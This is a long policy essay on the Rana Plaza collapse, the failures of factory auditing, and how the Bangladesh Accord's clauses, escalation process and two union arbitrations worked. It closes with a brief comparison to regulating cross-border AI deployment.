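# Binding supply-chain agreements signed after disasters, and whether they could govern AI deployment across borders

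## Rana Plaza, binding agreements and the question for AI

A binding supply-chain agreement is a contract in which companies accept duties towards the workers who make their goods in factories the companies do not own. Unlike an ordinary corporate promise, it lets the other signatories, usually trade unions, take a company that breaks it to court or to arbitration, a private hearing whose decision both sides have agreed in advance to accept as final. The best-known example is the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh (the Accord), which clothing brands and unions signed in May 2013, three weeks after Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Under the Accord, foreign brands answered to unions for the safety of buildings that Bangladeshi officials had failed to police. Artificial intelligence raises a related problem,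 because a company that one country turns away can often set up in another.

### The collapse

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building in Savar, outside Dhaka, with shops and a bank on its lower floors and five garment factories above them. On 23 April 2013 cracks appeared in its pillars. *Broken Dreams* (2013), an investigation by the Bangladeshi human rights group Odhikar, reports that a local engineer judged the building vulnerable and asked for an immediate expert inspection. The owner, Sohel Rana, a local leader of the ruling party's youth wing, told journalists that the crack was not dangerous. The factories sent their workers home. One machine operator told Odhikar that managers kept the workers' time cards to make sure they came back.

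The workers came back the next morning and refused to go in, but Rana and the factory owners forced them. When the power failed, diesel generators started up on the upper floors and shook the building, which collapsed at 8:58 a.m. Counts of the dead range from 1,127 to 1,138, and about 2,500 people survived with injuries.

A government committee found several causes for the collapse, according to CBS News' *Bangladesh gov't probe blames owners in building collapse*. Part of the building stood on a filled-in pond, the iron rods and cement were of very poor quality, and the structure was not designed to carry industrial machinery. Accounts of the permits conflict. CBS News reported that Rana had permission for six storeys and added two illegally. The Daily Star's *Rana Plaza was built poorly*, which covers the same committee's findings, reports that the municipality approved six floors and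 later four more. Odhikar's account suggests how both could be true, since it says the municipality approved the extra floors but Rana Plaza never had the permission that commercial buildings also needed from the capital's development authority.

Bangladesh had a building code, a permit system and a factory licence, but it lacked the people to enforce them. After the collapse, the labour ministry suspended seven inspectors because they had renewed the factories' licences without visiting, according to the Associated Press story in Vatican Radio's *Bangladesh says 7 inspectors failed to check doomed factories* (2013). One of the five factories had run without a licence since 2008. The country had 50 such inspectors for more than 240,000 factories.

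The courts have been slow as well. In September 2026 a Dhaka judge who was due to give judgment in the corruption case over the building's construction ordered fresh arguments instead (BSS, *Court to hear arguments afresh in Rana Plaza corruption case*, 2026). The trial over the Tazreen factory fire, which killed 112 workers five months before Rana Plaza fell, was still hearing testimony that November (Khan, *14 years on, Tazreen factory fire trial yet to finish recording testimony*, 2026). The inspectorate now acts at least some of the time. In July 2026 it halted production at three garment factories over building safety (Singsit, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*, 2026).

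### How an order reached the building

A lawsuit against Loblaws, Canada's largest retailer, provides the clearest record of how foreign orders reached Rana Plaza. The labour-law scholar Doorey (2025) reconstructs the case in *Lost in Translation*. Loblaws owned no factories in Bangladesh and ordered clothes for its Joe Fresh line from a supplier, Pearl Global. From 2007 Pearl passed some of the work to another company, New Wave, with Loblaws' knowledge and consent. The contract between Loblaws and Pearl named New Wave as a supplier, but New Wave never signed it. By 2013 New Wave employed more than 1,600 people in Rana Plaza, and Loblaws' orders made up about half of its work. Loblaws' representatives had visited the building.

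That chain was short and fairly open, but many brands are further removed from the factories they use. Robert Kuttner, in The American Prospect (2013), describes how they leave the whole search for a factory to an intermediary such as Li & Fung of Hong Kong, which had more than 7,700 clients and 15,000 suppliers. The intermediary finds several competing factories, and contracts last only a few months so that a cheaper rival can take the next order. This gives factory owners little reason to spend money on structural safety. After the collapse, Walmart insisted it had not known that a subcontractor had made jeans for its shops at Rana Plaza, and the subcontractor blamed a rogue employee.

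Loblaws had a supplier code that required every supplier and subcontractor to obey local law and keep a safe workplace. The company could cancel orders from any that did not, but the code gave workers nothing they could use. Survivors and relatives of the dead sued in Ontario in 2015, arguing that Loblaws had accepted responsibility for the workers' safety. The judge threw the claim out in 2017, holding that Loblaws owed New Wave's workers no duty and had no control over their employer. Doorey's objection, that it is unclear what the code was for if Loblaws could not influence New Wave, is hard to answer. *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim* (Pitel, 2018) reports that the appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2018 because the law of Bangladesh governed the claims and most of them came too late. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case in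 2019.

### Why the audits failed

Buyers in the 2000s relied on social audits, in which a commercial firm visits a factory and checks it against the buyer's code. Loblaws hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas, and New Wave had basic audits in 2011 and 2012, for which the factory paid US$1,200 each. Loblaws did not take the option of adding a structural check for a further US$2,000. The two audits still found 30 violations, including a missing factory licence, and the 2011 report had photographs of illegal floors jutting out over the original building. Doorey found that neither Loblaws nor the auditor followed up on any of this. In January 2013 Loblaws moved its auditing to another firm, whose first visit to New Wave was due on the day the building fell.

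Loblaws was not unusual. The Worker Rights Consortium is a labour-monitoring group that helped press for the Accord. Its report *The Lesson of Rana Plaza* argues that brands' checklists never covered structural soundness or enclosed exit stairwells, the two things most likely to determine whether workers survived. Auditors can also give reassurance on matters outside their competence. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, auditing a different factory in Rana Plaza, described the building as of "good construction quality", according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (2019).

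The fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, suggests that buyers needed more than a longer checklist, because the factory's auditors did look at fire safety. Its main customer was KiK, a German discount chain. On 20 August 2012, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*, the factory received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for decent working conditions. The Italian company RINA issued it after a subcontractor in Karachi had done the audit. On 11 September the factory burned, and about 260 people died.

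Accounts partly differ on what the auditors should have seen. Karamat Ali of the Pakistan Institute of Labour Education and Research says in Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* that the factory stored chemicals in its basement and had sealed its exits and windows. A former president of the local industrial estate's association blames sabotage for the fire, but even if he is right, that would not explain the sealed exits. A man who worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came.

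RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard when audited, about two months before the fire, but not on the day of the fire. KiK states in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi [Pakistan]* that an independent firm audited the factory four times until no fire-safety findings were left. If both accounts are accurate, a factory could pass every check, hold a fresh certificate and become deadly within weeks, which is a worse result for auditing than one careless inspector would be.

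*RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* explains why safety audits fail. Its publisher, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, is not neutral, having worked with the victims' families on legal action against KiK and RINA. The factory or the brand pays the auditor, so an owner who wants a certificate without paying for repairs can look for a lenient firm. Owners often know the date of the visit. Auditors tick boxes and seldom interview workers away from the factory. The brands that demand certificates also push prices down. Auditors who get it wrong face almost no legal risk. The Clean Clothes Campaign adds that the report goes to whoever paid for it, so neither the workers nor the factory's other customers learn what it contains.

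### Four tools

Making buyers and suppliers behave responsibly therefore takes something other than private audits. Four tools come up repeatedly in the debate over what that should be.

A *binding agreement* is a contract that a court or arbitrator can enforce. The Accord, for example, began with 40 brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, and provided for independent inspections, published results and arbitration. By September 2026, 300 brands and retailers had signed its successor, which also covers Pakistan, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

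A *disclosure rule* makes companies report on their supply chain without forbidding any purchase. One example is the American conflict-minerals law, section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Companies listed in the United States that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold must investigate whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or a neighbouring country, and must publish what they find. Congress passed the law in response to a long war that armed groups were funding partly with minerals, not a single accident, and it did not need companies' agreement. Its origins therefore differ from those of the Accord, with which it is sometimes grouped.

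A *check at the point of entry* uses a state's control of its own territory to enforce a standard on something from abroad. In port state control, for example, inspectors board a foreign ship when it docks and can hold it there until the owner fixes any problems, even if the country whose flag it flies has certified it. The port state does not need that country's cooperation.

The last type is the *voluntary programme*, in which companies set their own rules and no outsider can enforce them. SA8000 certification is an example. The closest rival to the Accord was the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety (the Alliance), which Walmart, Gap and 15 other North American companies announced in July 2013. Kuttner dismissed the plan at its launch for having no penalties, no enforceable rights and no role for unions. That criticism doesn't cover how the Alliance performed over the next five years.

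### Relocation

All four tools face the problem of relocation, meaning that an activity moves to, or grows faster in, a country where rules are weaker or unenforced. *Stitching Together* (Kumar and Mahoney, 2014) describes a case from the American garment industry. In the mid-twentieth century, unions in New York had won contracts under which clothing companies sent work only to unionised factories at a decent price. When a company moved an order from a union shop in New York to a non-union one in Jersey City, organisers drove through the Holland Tunnel, picketed the new factory and recruited its workers. When companies began sending the work to Santo Domingo and Jakarta, the organisers could not follow, even though the companies and their customers were still in the United States.

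Customers can sometimes get a company to reverse a relocation. Fruit of the Loom, the American clothing company, shut a factory in Honduras after its 1,200 workers unionised. It reopened the factory in 2009, after as many as 132 universities had cut ties with its subsidiary or pledged to. The pressure worked because the company still had the same customers after it moved production.

Cambodia's experience suggests the opposite. Under a 1999 agreement, the United States let in more Cambodian clothing if inspections found that factories respected labour rights. Kuttner credits the deal with higher wages, stronger unions and a rise in clothing exports from $26 million in 1995 to $1.9 billion in 2004, although the 1995 figure predates the agreement by four years. The labour standards lasted about as long as the trade incentive. When the worldwide quota system expired, buyers were free to look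 for the cheapest producer anywhere, and Cambodian owners turned on the unions.

In the AI version of the problem, developers are the companies that build AI models, and deployers are the companies that use them on people or in a business. Suppose a deployer wants to sell an AI system that gives medical advice with no doctor involved, and one country's regulator refuses. The deployer can move its operation to a second country and keep serving patients in the first over the internet, or it can sell to patients in the second country, where no regulator objects. Only selling to the second country's patients resembles what happened in clothing, where the danger moved to other people. If the deployer serves the first country's patients from abroad, the danger returns to the country that refused it, and that country has nothing physical to stop at its border.

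The parties' roles also differ. In clothing, the well-known company with a reputation to protect was the buyer, which could threaten to stop ordering. In AI, that company is more often the seller, a developer or a provider of computing, which could threaten to stop supplying. That threat won't work if the deployer can switch to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. No published proposal appears to model an AI agreement on the Accord, so these parallels are inferences.

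The debate has four main positions, all developed for goods and ships before anyone applied them to AI. The unions that signed the Accord, the Worker Rights Consortium and the Clean Clothes Campaign favour enforceable contracts. Kumar and Mahoney call the Accord a historic step but expect it to fall short unless workers also organise inside the factories. The main sceptics of rules on buyers are researchers who studied the conflict-minerals law, including the political scientist Laura Seay and the economist Dominic Parker, who argue that it hurt the Congolese miners it was meant to help. The third position is that states should check at the point of entry, as governments do when they inspect foreign ships in their ports. Kuttner similarly calls for binding labour standards in trade law. Walmart, Gap and the other companies behind the Alliance held the fourth position, preferring a voluntary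 programme.

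## The case for enforceable contracts: what the Bangladesh Accord required

A clothing brand's decisions about price, deadlines and repeat orders largely determine what a factory owner can spend on the building. Yet before 2013 a brand owed the people inside that building no duty that a court would enforce, as the survivors of Rana Plaza found when they sued Loblaws. The unions and campaigners behind the Accord set out to create such a duty. They included IndustriALL, an international federation of manufacturing unions; UNI Global Union, its counterpart for shop and service workers; the Worker Rights Consortium; and the Clean Clothes Campaign. They argued that because brands control prices and orders, brands should owe a duty over factory safety that someone other than the brands could enforce.

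### How prices affect buildings

There is good evidence that buyers have more bargaining power than factories. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports a survey of 223 clothing factories in Bangladesh. Between 2011 and 2016, the average price they received per garment fell from $5.03 to $4.64, and the time buyers allowed for making and shipping an order fell from 93 days to 86. The average profit margin in 2016 was 7.69%, though owners may not be candid about their profits.

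*Squeezed Dry* (Hachfeld and Eckerlein, 2026), a report for the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, draws on nine interviews with people who negotiate or fill orders in Bangladesh. Many described buyers who arrive with a fixed target price and expect the factory to meet it whatever its costs. Many factories take orders at or below cost in slack months to keep their lines running. After inflation, importers in the European Union paid about 30% less for a cotton T-shirt in 2025 than in 2001.

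Low prices affect safety partly through rent. Anner quotes the economist Michael Piore, who observed that a clothing factory pays for its building even when orders dry up. Owners therefore look for cheap, substandard premises and crowd people and stock into them, blocking the aisles and exits.

The owners who forced people into Rana Plaza and the state that failed to inspect it are also to blame. The case for binding brands still holds, because brands have influence over the factory and are within reach of a court.

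Many brands had already joined voluntary programmes that promised safe factories. In *Making Global Corporations' Labor Rights Commitments Legally Enforceable*, a briefing for the Worker Rights Consortium, Hensler and Blasi (2013) point out that the harshest penalty in those programmes was expulsion, which frees a company from its promises and does nothing for the workers.

The same reasoning supports making unions the enforcers, since brands have little reason to take one another to arbitration. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about the Bangladesh Safety Accord* objects that no workers' representatives had signed the rival plan from Walmart and Gap, so nobody in it had an interest in enforcing it. Universities also held a company to account when they cut ties with Fruit of the Loom, so Grinter, writing for IndustriALL, went too far in calling unions the only actors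 able to ensure accountability.

Before the Accord, the contracts of New York's garment unions had already bound "jobbers", companies that marketed clothes but did not make them. *Lead Firms, Joint Liability and the Regulation of Work* (2014), a conference paper, describes how those contracts inspired newer attempts to negotiate with buyers. International Labor Rights Forum's *Future of Fashion* (2019) groups the Accord with two other enforceable agreements, an Indonesian protocol on union rights and the Fruit of the Loom agreement in Honduras. The Accord stood out for its scale, with 217 signatory brands by April 2017.

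### Who signed and who could complain

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) has 25 clauses and ran for five years. Brands and unions signed it, but factory owners did not, so every duty concerning a factory was written as something a brand had to require of its supplier.

Each brand sorted its factories into three tiers. First-tier factories had to make at least about 30% of the brand's Bangladeshi volume, and they got inspections, repairs and fire-safety training. The second tier covered other major or long-term suppliers, which got inspections and repairs but no training. Together, the two tiers had to make at least about 65% of that volume.

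The third tier was for factories that received occasional orders from a brand or sold it less than 10% of their output. They got an initial inspection, and any found to be high-risk were then treated as second-tier. According to Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), companies suggested the tiers because factories were more likely to act where a buyer had more influence.

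A steering committee ran the programme, with up to three seats each for the unions and the companies. Its neutral chair came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. The committee hired the chief inspector, approved the budget and heard disputes. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government had places only on an advisory board.

Clause 5 made the contract enforceable. A party took its complaint first to the committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitration, and the winner could enforce the award in the courts of the loser's home country under the New York Convention, the 1958 treaty on foreign arbitration awards. Hensler and Blasi note that every signatory company's home country had joined the treaty. A court there could refuse to enforce an award only on narrow grounds, such as an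 improperly formed tribunal, and the company had to prove them.

The Accord's arbitration clause would have removed most of the obstacles that defeated the claim against Loblaws. A brand that signed had accepted the duty in writing, and a judge asked to enforce an arbitration award would not reconsider whether that duty existed. However, standing, the right to bring a claim, was narrow. Clause 5 covered only disputes between the parties, so an injured worker could not use it alone. Neither could the Clean Clothes Campaign or the Worker Rights Consortium, which signed only as witnesses.

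The Accord's drafting also left a gap in the appeal process. According to its *Implementation Team Report*, which the signatories produced in July 2013, the chair had no vote, so the committee could split three against three. Clause 5 allowed an appeal only against a "decision", and a tied committee might not have made one. When the unions went to arbitration, the tribunal first had to rule on whether they had met the conditions of clause 5, and in 2017 it found that they had.

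Gap refused this clause. On 13 May 2013 the company announced that it would sign at once if the parties changed how they resolved disputes. It wanted removal from the programme to be the only consequence of ignoring an arbitrator's order, which would have made the Accord a voluntary scheme. Gap and other American retailers said they feared unlimited liability in American courts.

Hensler and Blasi reply that big lawsuits against American companies seldom allege a broken contract. They usually allege that the company broke a law or injured someone, and the Accord created no new claims of that kind. Two American companies, PVH and Abercrombie & Fitch, had signed, as had H&M and Inditex, which have many shops in the United States. The argument is persuasive on injury claims. Hensler and Blasi even suggest that signing would help protect a brand from them, and the legal scholar Salminen (2018),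 in *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, asks whether buyers could come to use such contracts to limit their liability. But Gap had some reason to worry about cost, because the Accord set no limit on what a brand might have to spend on repairs.

### One factory, from listing to repair

Suppose a factory with 900 workers on the upper floors of a six-storey building in Dhaka makes shirts for a German retailer that has signed the Accord.

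Under clause 19, each brand must first report all its Bangladeshi suppliers, including subcontractors, and then keep the list up to date. In July 2013 the Accord's organisers asked the first 70 signatories how many storeys each building had, which floors the factory occupied, how many people worked there and whether other factories or businesses shared the building. Nobody had collected most of this information comprehensively before. Rana Plaza would have stood out on such a form. The duty to list subcontractors also addresses Walmart's explanation that it had not known who was making its jeans.

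Engineers then inspect the factories. Clause 8 bars the chief inspector from working for a brand, a union or a factory while in the role. The committee cannot interfere with when the inspector visits or what the inspector publishes unless it has clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. Factory owners can therefore no longer pick a lenient auditor, as they could in the private system. The brands still pay for the inspector, but jointly, so no single brand can replace an inspector whose findings it dislikes.

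A brand's own inspection results can count if its programme is good, but the Accord's engineers must still visit the factory at least once. In most factories, this was the first visit ever by a qualified building safety engineer, according to *Bangladesh Accord* (2017) by the four campaign groups that witnessed the contract: the Worker Rights Consortium, the Clean Clothes Campaign, the Maquila Solidarity Network and the International Labor Rights Forum.

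The inspector has two weeks to finish a written report, which goes to the factory's managers, its workers' representatives, the brands and the committee. The report and any repair plan become public within six weeks of the inspection. If the inspector finds severe and imminent danger, they must tell the managers, workers' representatives and unions immediately.

The publication requirement addresses a failure that had already led to deaths. A fire at the Garib & Garib sweater factory killed 21 workers in 2010. Some brands said afterwards that they had noticed the dangers and stopped ordering, but they had not told the factory's other customers or the authorities, and the factory had kept operating.

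If engineers find that a factory's columns are overloaded and its stairwells have no fire doors, Clause 12 obliges the retailer to make the factory fix both by compulsory deadlines. Loblaws' audits of New Wave had led to no such follow-up. The Accord's staff published each factory's repair plan online with a deadline for every item, and marked an item as corrected only after an engineer had checked the work. The programme still publishes these plans. It covered 1,766 factories in Bangladesh on 30 September 2026, according to the International Accord.

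Clause 13 requires the retailer to make the factory keep its workers employed and paid for up to six months if some floors close for safety repairs. Without this rule, workers who report a danger lose their income. Clause 15 also requires the retailer to make the factory respect workers' right to stay out of a building they reasonably believe is unsafe, with no loss of pay.

The Clean Clothes Campaign and the Maquila Solidarity Network, a Canadian labour-rights group, argue that the right to refuse to enter an unsafe building would have prevented the deaths at Rana Plaza. Workers there did refuse to go in, but the owners forced them, so the right would have prevented the deaths only if the owners had respected it. The clause gives such owners a financial reason to comply, because a factory that breaks the rule can lose its customers.

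IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord announces first factories to complete safety recommendations* (2015) reports that the first two factories completed their plans in May 2015, two years after the Accord began. If a factory refuses to complete its plan, clause 21 requires the retailer to give notice, then a warning, and then end the business relationship. As the Accord's staff applied this rule, the owner lost the business of every signatory brand at all the factories he or she controlled.

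A single brand's threat to leave is weak when the factory has other customers to fall back on, as Garib & Garib did. By acting together, the brands removed most of that fallback.

### Repairs, prices and order volumes

A threat to stop ordering does little good if a factory cannot afford the repairs. Clause 22 therefore required brands to negotiate terms that made it financially feasible for first- and second-tier factories to stay safe and carry out the inspector's instructions. A brand could do this through the price it paid, a loan, a joint investment, donor or government money, or by paying for the repairs directly. Early company signatories asked for these options, and the unions and campaigners accepted them because they cared more about whether factories got the money than about how they got it.

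It is hard to say whether it did, because brands did not have to tell the Accord's staff what they had agreed with each factory or how much they had spent. By 2017 the four groups knew that many factories had received substantial help, that brands had wrongly refused others, and that some had not asked for fear of offending a buyer, but they did not know how many factories were in each position. They wanted the next contract to remove the "wiggle room" in clause 22 through clearer duties, enforcement by the Accord's own staff and reporting on finance.

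Prices are an imperfect test of compliance with clause 22, because it set no minimum and a brand could meet it with a loan while paying less per shirt. Anner found that the price of Bangladeshi trousers exported to the United States fell by 13% after Rana Plaza. Cheaper cotton does not explain the fall, since cotton became more expensive over the last two years of that period. But many of the biggest American buyers had not signed the Accord, so the fall is better evidence about the market than about the clause.

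*Garment Supply Chains Since Rana Plaza* (2019), by the Garment Supply Chain Governance Project, provides stronger evidence. The study covers 79 brands and retailers in four rich countries and managers at 152 Bangladeshi factories. It associates Accord membership with more pressure on suppliers, but also with longer relationships and steadier orders, though it could not cleanly separate the Accord's effect from that of other initiatives.

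Clause 23 was meant to produce steadier orders. For at least the first two years, each brand had to keep its orders from first- and second-tier factories at or above the level of the year before the Accord. An owner deciding whether to pay for new columns could then expect to still have customers when the work was finished. Together with clause 21, this meant that owners stood to gain by making repairs and to lose by refusing.

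The promise applied only while the factory met the brand's terms and the business remained "commercially viable" for the brand. The Accord did not define that phrase or name anyone to judge it, so a brand that found a cheaper factory in another country could argue that staying was no longer viable. The promise lapsed after two years.

Only PVH and the German retailer Tchibo had signed the earlier version of the contract. It required a brand that cut off a factory for refusing to make repairs to move the orders to another factory in Bangladesh where possible. Companies had this duty removed from the Accord, and in return they agreed to a five-year programme instead of a two-year one. The Accord bound brands to standards wherever they bought in Bangladesh, but it did little to keep them from moving orders to other countries.

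Under clause 24, each brand paid towards the inspections, training and staff in proportion to its Bangladeshi volume, up to $500,000 a year, or $2.5 million over five years. The cap did not cover repairs, which fell under clause 22. Anner puts the whole budget at about $11 million a year, which paid for around 94 engineers and other staff. Divided equally among 217 brands, it would have come to roughly $50,000 each.

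Joint funding also spared brands from deciding factory by factory whether to pay for a structural check, a decision Loblaws got wrong at New Wave.

### What the contract could not reach

Softex Sweater, a Dhaka factory with 3,500 workers, showed the limits of a contract that factory owners had not signed. In March 2014 the Accord's engineers found serious structural flaws there and at a neighbouring factory. A review panel ordered the evacuation of six floors in the two adjoining buildings and let work continue on the other floors, according to an update by the Clean Clothes Campaign (2014). The Independent's *Demands for safer factories behind thousands of job losses in Bangladesh* reports that Softex dismissed its whole workforce without compensation. The managing director, Rezwan Selim, refused a request from the Accord's staff to reopen. In The Daily Star's *Two owners turn down request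 to reopen factories* he blamed the inspectors for the closure and suggested he would claim his losses from the Accord.

Clause 13 should have protected those workers, but its only penalty for the factory was the loss of orders, which means little to an owner who has already closed. Nor does the clause clearly make the brands liable, since it commits them to "require" their suppliers to keep paying. The Clean Clothes Campaign held that brands and factories were jointly responsible for the wages. By June 2014, it was complaining that brands had not made the owners who refused to pay do so (*The Bangladesh Safety Accord*, 2014).

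Liberty Fashion had similar trouble to Softex. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Factory inspection* reports that the factory closed for repairs expected to take weeks. Months later the owner had neither done the work nor paid the workers, and several buyers had cut their orders or left.

The word "require" also leaves room for dispute over repairs. The four groups treat any missed deadline at a factory as a breach by its buyer, but a brand could answer that it had met the clause by requiring the repair and that the factory had refused. Clause 14 was even weaker, since brands had only to make "reasonable efforts" to find jobs with safe suppliers for workers dismissed after a factory lost its orders.

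The contract also depended on the Bangladeshi state. The engineers could recommend an evacuation, but only the authorities could order one. The review panel had one engineer from the Accord, one from the Alliance and two from the government side, and it could overturn a recommendation only if all four agreed.

The state could undo what the signatories had agreed on safety committees. Clause 17 called for workers in factories without a union to elect their representatives, but it also required the safety committees to follow Bangladeshi law. In 2015 the government issued rules under which existing worker-management committees would appoint the representatives. According to the four groups, this in practice let managers choose them.

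Finally, the public could not see which brands bought from which factories, because under clause 19 the Accord published a single list of factories and kept their links to brands confidential. Anyone could look up a factory that was two years late in installing fire doors, but not the companies that had a duty to make it install them. Outsiders could trace responsibility only where they knew a brand's suppliers from another source. Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety* recounts that in 2015 the four groups checked the repair records of H&M's most trusted suppliers and found most of them far behind schedule.

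## How the Accord was enforced against factories and brands

The Accord's staff could order every signatory brand to stop buying from a factory, and by September 2023 they had barred 224 factories this way. The Accord's unions could take a brand to arbitration. They brought two cases during the first Accord's five years, and both brands settled before a hearing.

### Warnings and terminations

The 2013 contract provided for notice, warning and termination. These became the three stages of a process called escalation, which the International Accord's *Signatory Monitoring Report* (2024) describes. A factory's buyers should attend a meeting at Stage 2, and from Stage 3 no signatory may order from the factory. If the owner fixes the problem, the factory leaves escalation once an engineer has checked the work.

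A factory can lose its business with signatories for refusing a temporary evacuation, making no progress on repairs or refusing to resolve a worker's safety complaint, according to the Accord's examples reproduced on WikiRate, a site that collects data on companies. Owners who commit fraud get no warnings, and signatories must stop doing business with them as soon as Accord staff verify the fraud.

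The Bangladesh Accord issued a termination notice against M. S. Dyeing, Printing & Finishing on 24 July 2018. The notice also barred signatories from using Navy Fashion and Navy Hosiery, which belonged to the same group, so the owner could not move the orders there.

On 1 September 2023, 227 factories were in Stage 1, 103 in Stage 2 and 224 in Stage 3. Another 391 had dealt with the problem after receiving a notice or warning, so more factories had complied than had lost their customers. Over the whole period, staff moved more factories into Stage 3 (225) than into Stage 2 (197), probably because fraud and shared ownership can take a factory straight to Stage 3.

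Owners had reason to take the threat of termination seriously, because more than 200 brands would leave together. The staff terminated nine factories in 2014 and 2015, then 42 in 2016 alone. A brand also gained little by leaving a factory early, because it stayed responsible for the factory for 18 months after taking it off its supplier list. The threat is weaker against an owner with many customers outside the Accord. The Accord's secretariat asks brands to urge any non-signatory buyers they know of at a troubled factory to join, which suggests that the threat of losing signatories' orders is not always enough.

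The escalation process often stalls before the last stage. In September 2023, 131 of the Stage 1 factories and 79 of the 103 Stage 2 factories had been at their current stage for more than a year. Some had a reason for the delay, such as a planned closure or an unanswered request for funding. But the secretariat found that most brands relied on the inspectors to chase factories, although owners responded well when a brand contacted them directly.

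In 2018, the Accord expected to have to leave Bangladesh that November, and its staff asked signatories to cut ties with 532 factories over slow repairs. Siddiqur Rahman, president of the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), objected in The Daily Star's *Accord list faulty* that most of the factories had nearly finished and many had stopped operating. The Accord's data show far fewer terminations, 27 in 2018 and 46 in 2019, but they cover only factories still in the programme in 2023, so closures may explain part of the gap. Many of the other owners probably got more time.

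The process is still in use. The RMG Sustainability Council, which now carries out the inspections, reports in its *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) that 341 of 1,881 factories were in Stages 1 and 2, 514 had left the process, and 1,026 had never entered it. Three factories reached Stage 3 that month.

### The two arbitrations

The unions accused two brands of failing to make their factories repair hazards on time and failing to ensure that the factories could pay for the repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018). The complaints went first to the Accord's steering committee, whose union and company members split evenly. The chair, from the International Labour Organization, repeatedly declined to vote.

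IndustriALL and UNI sent a notice of arbitration to one brand on 8 July 2016 and to a second brand on 11 October. The parties then chose The Hague as the legal seat and agreed to use the standard rules of the United Nations trade-law commission (UNCITRAL). The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation that also handles disputes between states, would administer the cases.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) describes how the first case began. The unions appointed Hans Petter Graver, a Norwegian professor, and the brand appointed Graham Dunning, a British lawyer. The two sides could not agree on a president, so on 3 February 2017 the Court's secretary-general appointed Donald Donovan, an American. The same three arbitrators heard both cases. The parties signed the terms in London on 17 March, eight months after the first notice.

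The Court then asked for a deposit of €150,000 per case, half from each side, so the unions paid €150,000 across the two cases and each brand paid €75,000.

Both brands argued that the tribunal could not hear the claims because the tied committee had made no majority "decision" to appeal against. The tribunal rejected this argument on 4 September 2017, in reasoning that Wolters Kluwer's *A Model for Business and Human Rights through International Arbitration* quotes at length. Under the brands' reading, the unions could have reached arbitration only if one of their own representatives had voted against the complaint, creating a majority to appeal against. The tribunal held that the signatories could not have intended such "gamesmanship". It found that a committee that had considered a complaint and tied had still reached a decision.

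This ruling is the most important legal result of the two cases because, had the brands won, company members could have blocked any complaint by voting together. The tribunal also held that the arbitrators would establish the facts themselves, not merely review the committee's work.

The brands filed a joint defence on 29 September. On 7 November the tribunal ordered the parties to hand over certain documents by 21 November, and on 22 November it issued a further order about them. The next day the unions and the first brand suspended their case, "including all deadlines related to document production". They settled on 15 December.

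The second case continued for another month. The unions filed their reply on 9 January 2018, and the tribunal issued another order on documents the following day. The parties settled on 18 January, two months before a hearing planned for the Peace Palace in The Hague.

In both cases, the brand settled soon after an order about documents. The brands may have settled because it would have been awkward to produce records of what they had paid their factories and what they knew about the factories' repairs, but neither side has explained the timing.

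The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a union fund for supply-chain workers. IndustriALL put the total from both brands at more than $2.3 million, about the same as the second settlement alone, so either the first brand paid little in cash or the total leaves out its payment.

On 26 June 2018 the parties told the tribunal that both brands had done what they had promised. The tribunal formally ended the cases on 17 July. In the first case, the unions and the brand each paid half the costs of the Court and the tribunal.

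### What the settlements left open

The tribunal had planned to decide whether the brands had broken the Accord and what remedies it could order. Because the brands and unions settled, it remains unclear whether a brand is in breach when a factory it buys from misses a deadline. The tribunal also did not say how much a brand must do to make repairs financially feasible, although that was half of the unions' complaint.

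The cases also left the New York Convention untested, since there was no award for a national court to enforce. The parties asked the tribunal only to end the cases, though they could have asked it to record each settlement as an award, which the unions could probably have enforced abroad like any other.

The brands' names remain secret. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Decision on Admissibility of Claims and Confidentiality* (2017) explains that the UNCITRAL rules make hearings private and allow an award to be published only with the parties' consent. The tribunal accepted that the public had an interest in the cases, but noted that the Accord protected brands' reputations by keeping their links to factories confidential. The unions had therefore agreed in 2013 to the confidentiality that later protected the companies they accused. Without the names, customers could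 not put pressure on the brands as universities had on Fruit of the Loom.

UNI's general secretary, Christy Hoffman, said the cases "prove the Accord's power to hold companies accountable". Jenny Holdcroft of IndustriALL called a settlement of that size on supply-chain safety previously unthinkable. Their claims have some merit, because the unions got money for repairs within two years of their first notice, while the survivors of Rana Plaza got nothing from Loblaws in court.

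Only two cases went to arbitration under a contract with more than 200 companies and 1,600 factories, and there are signs that the threat of arbitration was not enough to make companies comply. In April 2021, campaign groups were still accusing signatories of failing to secure the promised repairs, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2021). Arbitration was also hard for the unions to use. They relied on the law firm Covington & Burling working for free, and the first case took two years from notice to close.

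The secretariat's data on repair costs give more support to the sceptics. By September 2023, factories had made 191 requests for financial help. The secretariat dismissed 61, and another 43 lapsed because the factory had closed, moved or become ineligible. It counted 78 as resolved, but in 41 of those the factory paid for the work itself. Brands offered adequate terms in the other 37, about a fifth of all requests. A separate Accord fund handled 21 more. Only one request had gone to the steering committee, the body that hears complaints against brands.

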